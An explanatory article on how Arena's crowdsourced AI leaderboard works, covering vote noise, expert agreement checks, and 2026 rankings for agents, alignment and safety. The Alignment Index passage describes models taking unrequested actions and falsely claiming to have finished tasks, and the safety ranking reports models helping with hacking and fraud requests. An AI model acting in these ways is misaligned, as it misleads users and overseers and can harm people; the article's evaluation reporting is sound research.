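Careless votes distort a ranking less per vote because they don't all favor the same model. In another study that Huang and colleagues cite, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Random votes pull every win rate toward 50%. At that 10% share, a true win rate of 55% becomes 54.5%, and models that were close can change places.

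### How visitors' votes compare with experts'

Arena's founders tested the votes in 2024. They asked experts to judge a sample of the same answers without seeing the models' names and to check facts with a search engine, which took the experts several minutes per pair. The experts agreed with visitors on 72% to 83% of the votes, almost as often as they agreed with each other (79% to 90%). But the sample included only comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with two much weaker models, so experts and visitors could agree much less often on today's leading models.

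Surge AI reached a far less favorable result, disagreeing with 52% of 500 votes from the leaderboard. In one of its examples, the winning answer included a made-up line from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. This factual error fits the finding that crowd workers miss false claims in confident answers. On matters of taste, however, a disagreement shows only that Surge's staff and the visitors like different things. Surge would also gain customers if developers stopped trusting free votes.

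Neither check shows whether people who choose a highly ranked model get more done with it. A visitor votes after reading two answers, usually before finding out whether the code runs in a real project or the advice works. To test this, researchers would have to assign people models of different ranks and measure the results of their work.

### Rankings that go beyond votes

In 2026 Arena added several rankings that depend less on preference. A leaderboard it launched in July considers the factual accuracy of answers as well as visitors' votes. Another, Agent Arena, ranks AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. People bring their own work, such as programming or financial analysis, and Arena scores the agents without pairwise votes.

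Arena randomly varies the parts of the agent, including the main model and any helper models. It then records whether the task succeeded, what the user said about it, whether the agent recovered from errors with its tools and whether it made up tools that don't exist. Because the parts are chosen at random, Arena can estimate how much each one improves or worsens the result. This comes closer to measuring usefulness than a vote between two answers does, although Arena still has to decide what counts as success and how to weight each signal.

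The Alignment Index, released in October, measures three bad behaviors: taking actions the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Votes are poorly suited to detecting false claims of finished work, because a visitor who believes the claim has a reason to vote for the model.

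In December Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* that Arena chose 735 dangerous requests, including hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Each model received every request five times in a sandbox with no internet access, and other models judged whether it had helped. The models helped in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

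M3.1 Flash helped at least once in five attempts on 68.3% of requests. If its 44.2% rate of helping had applied equally to every request, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have refused some requests consistently and helped with others most of the time. A single attempt per request would not have shown this. Visitors supplied the requests for this ranking but did not score the responses, so its accuracy depends on the model judges.
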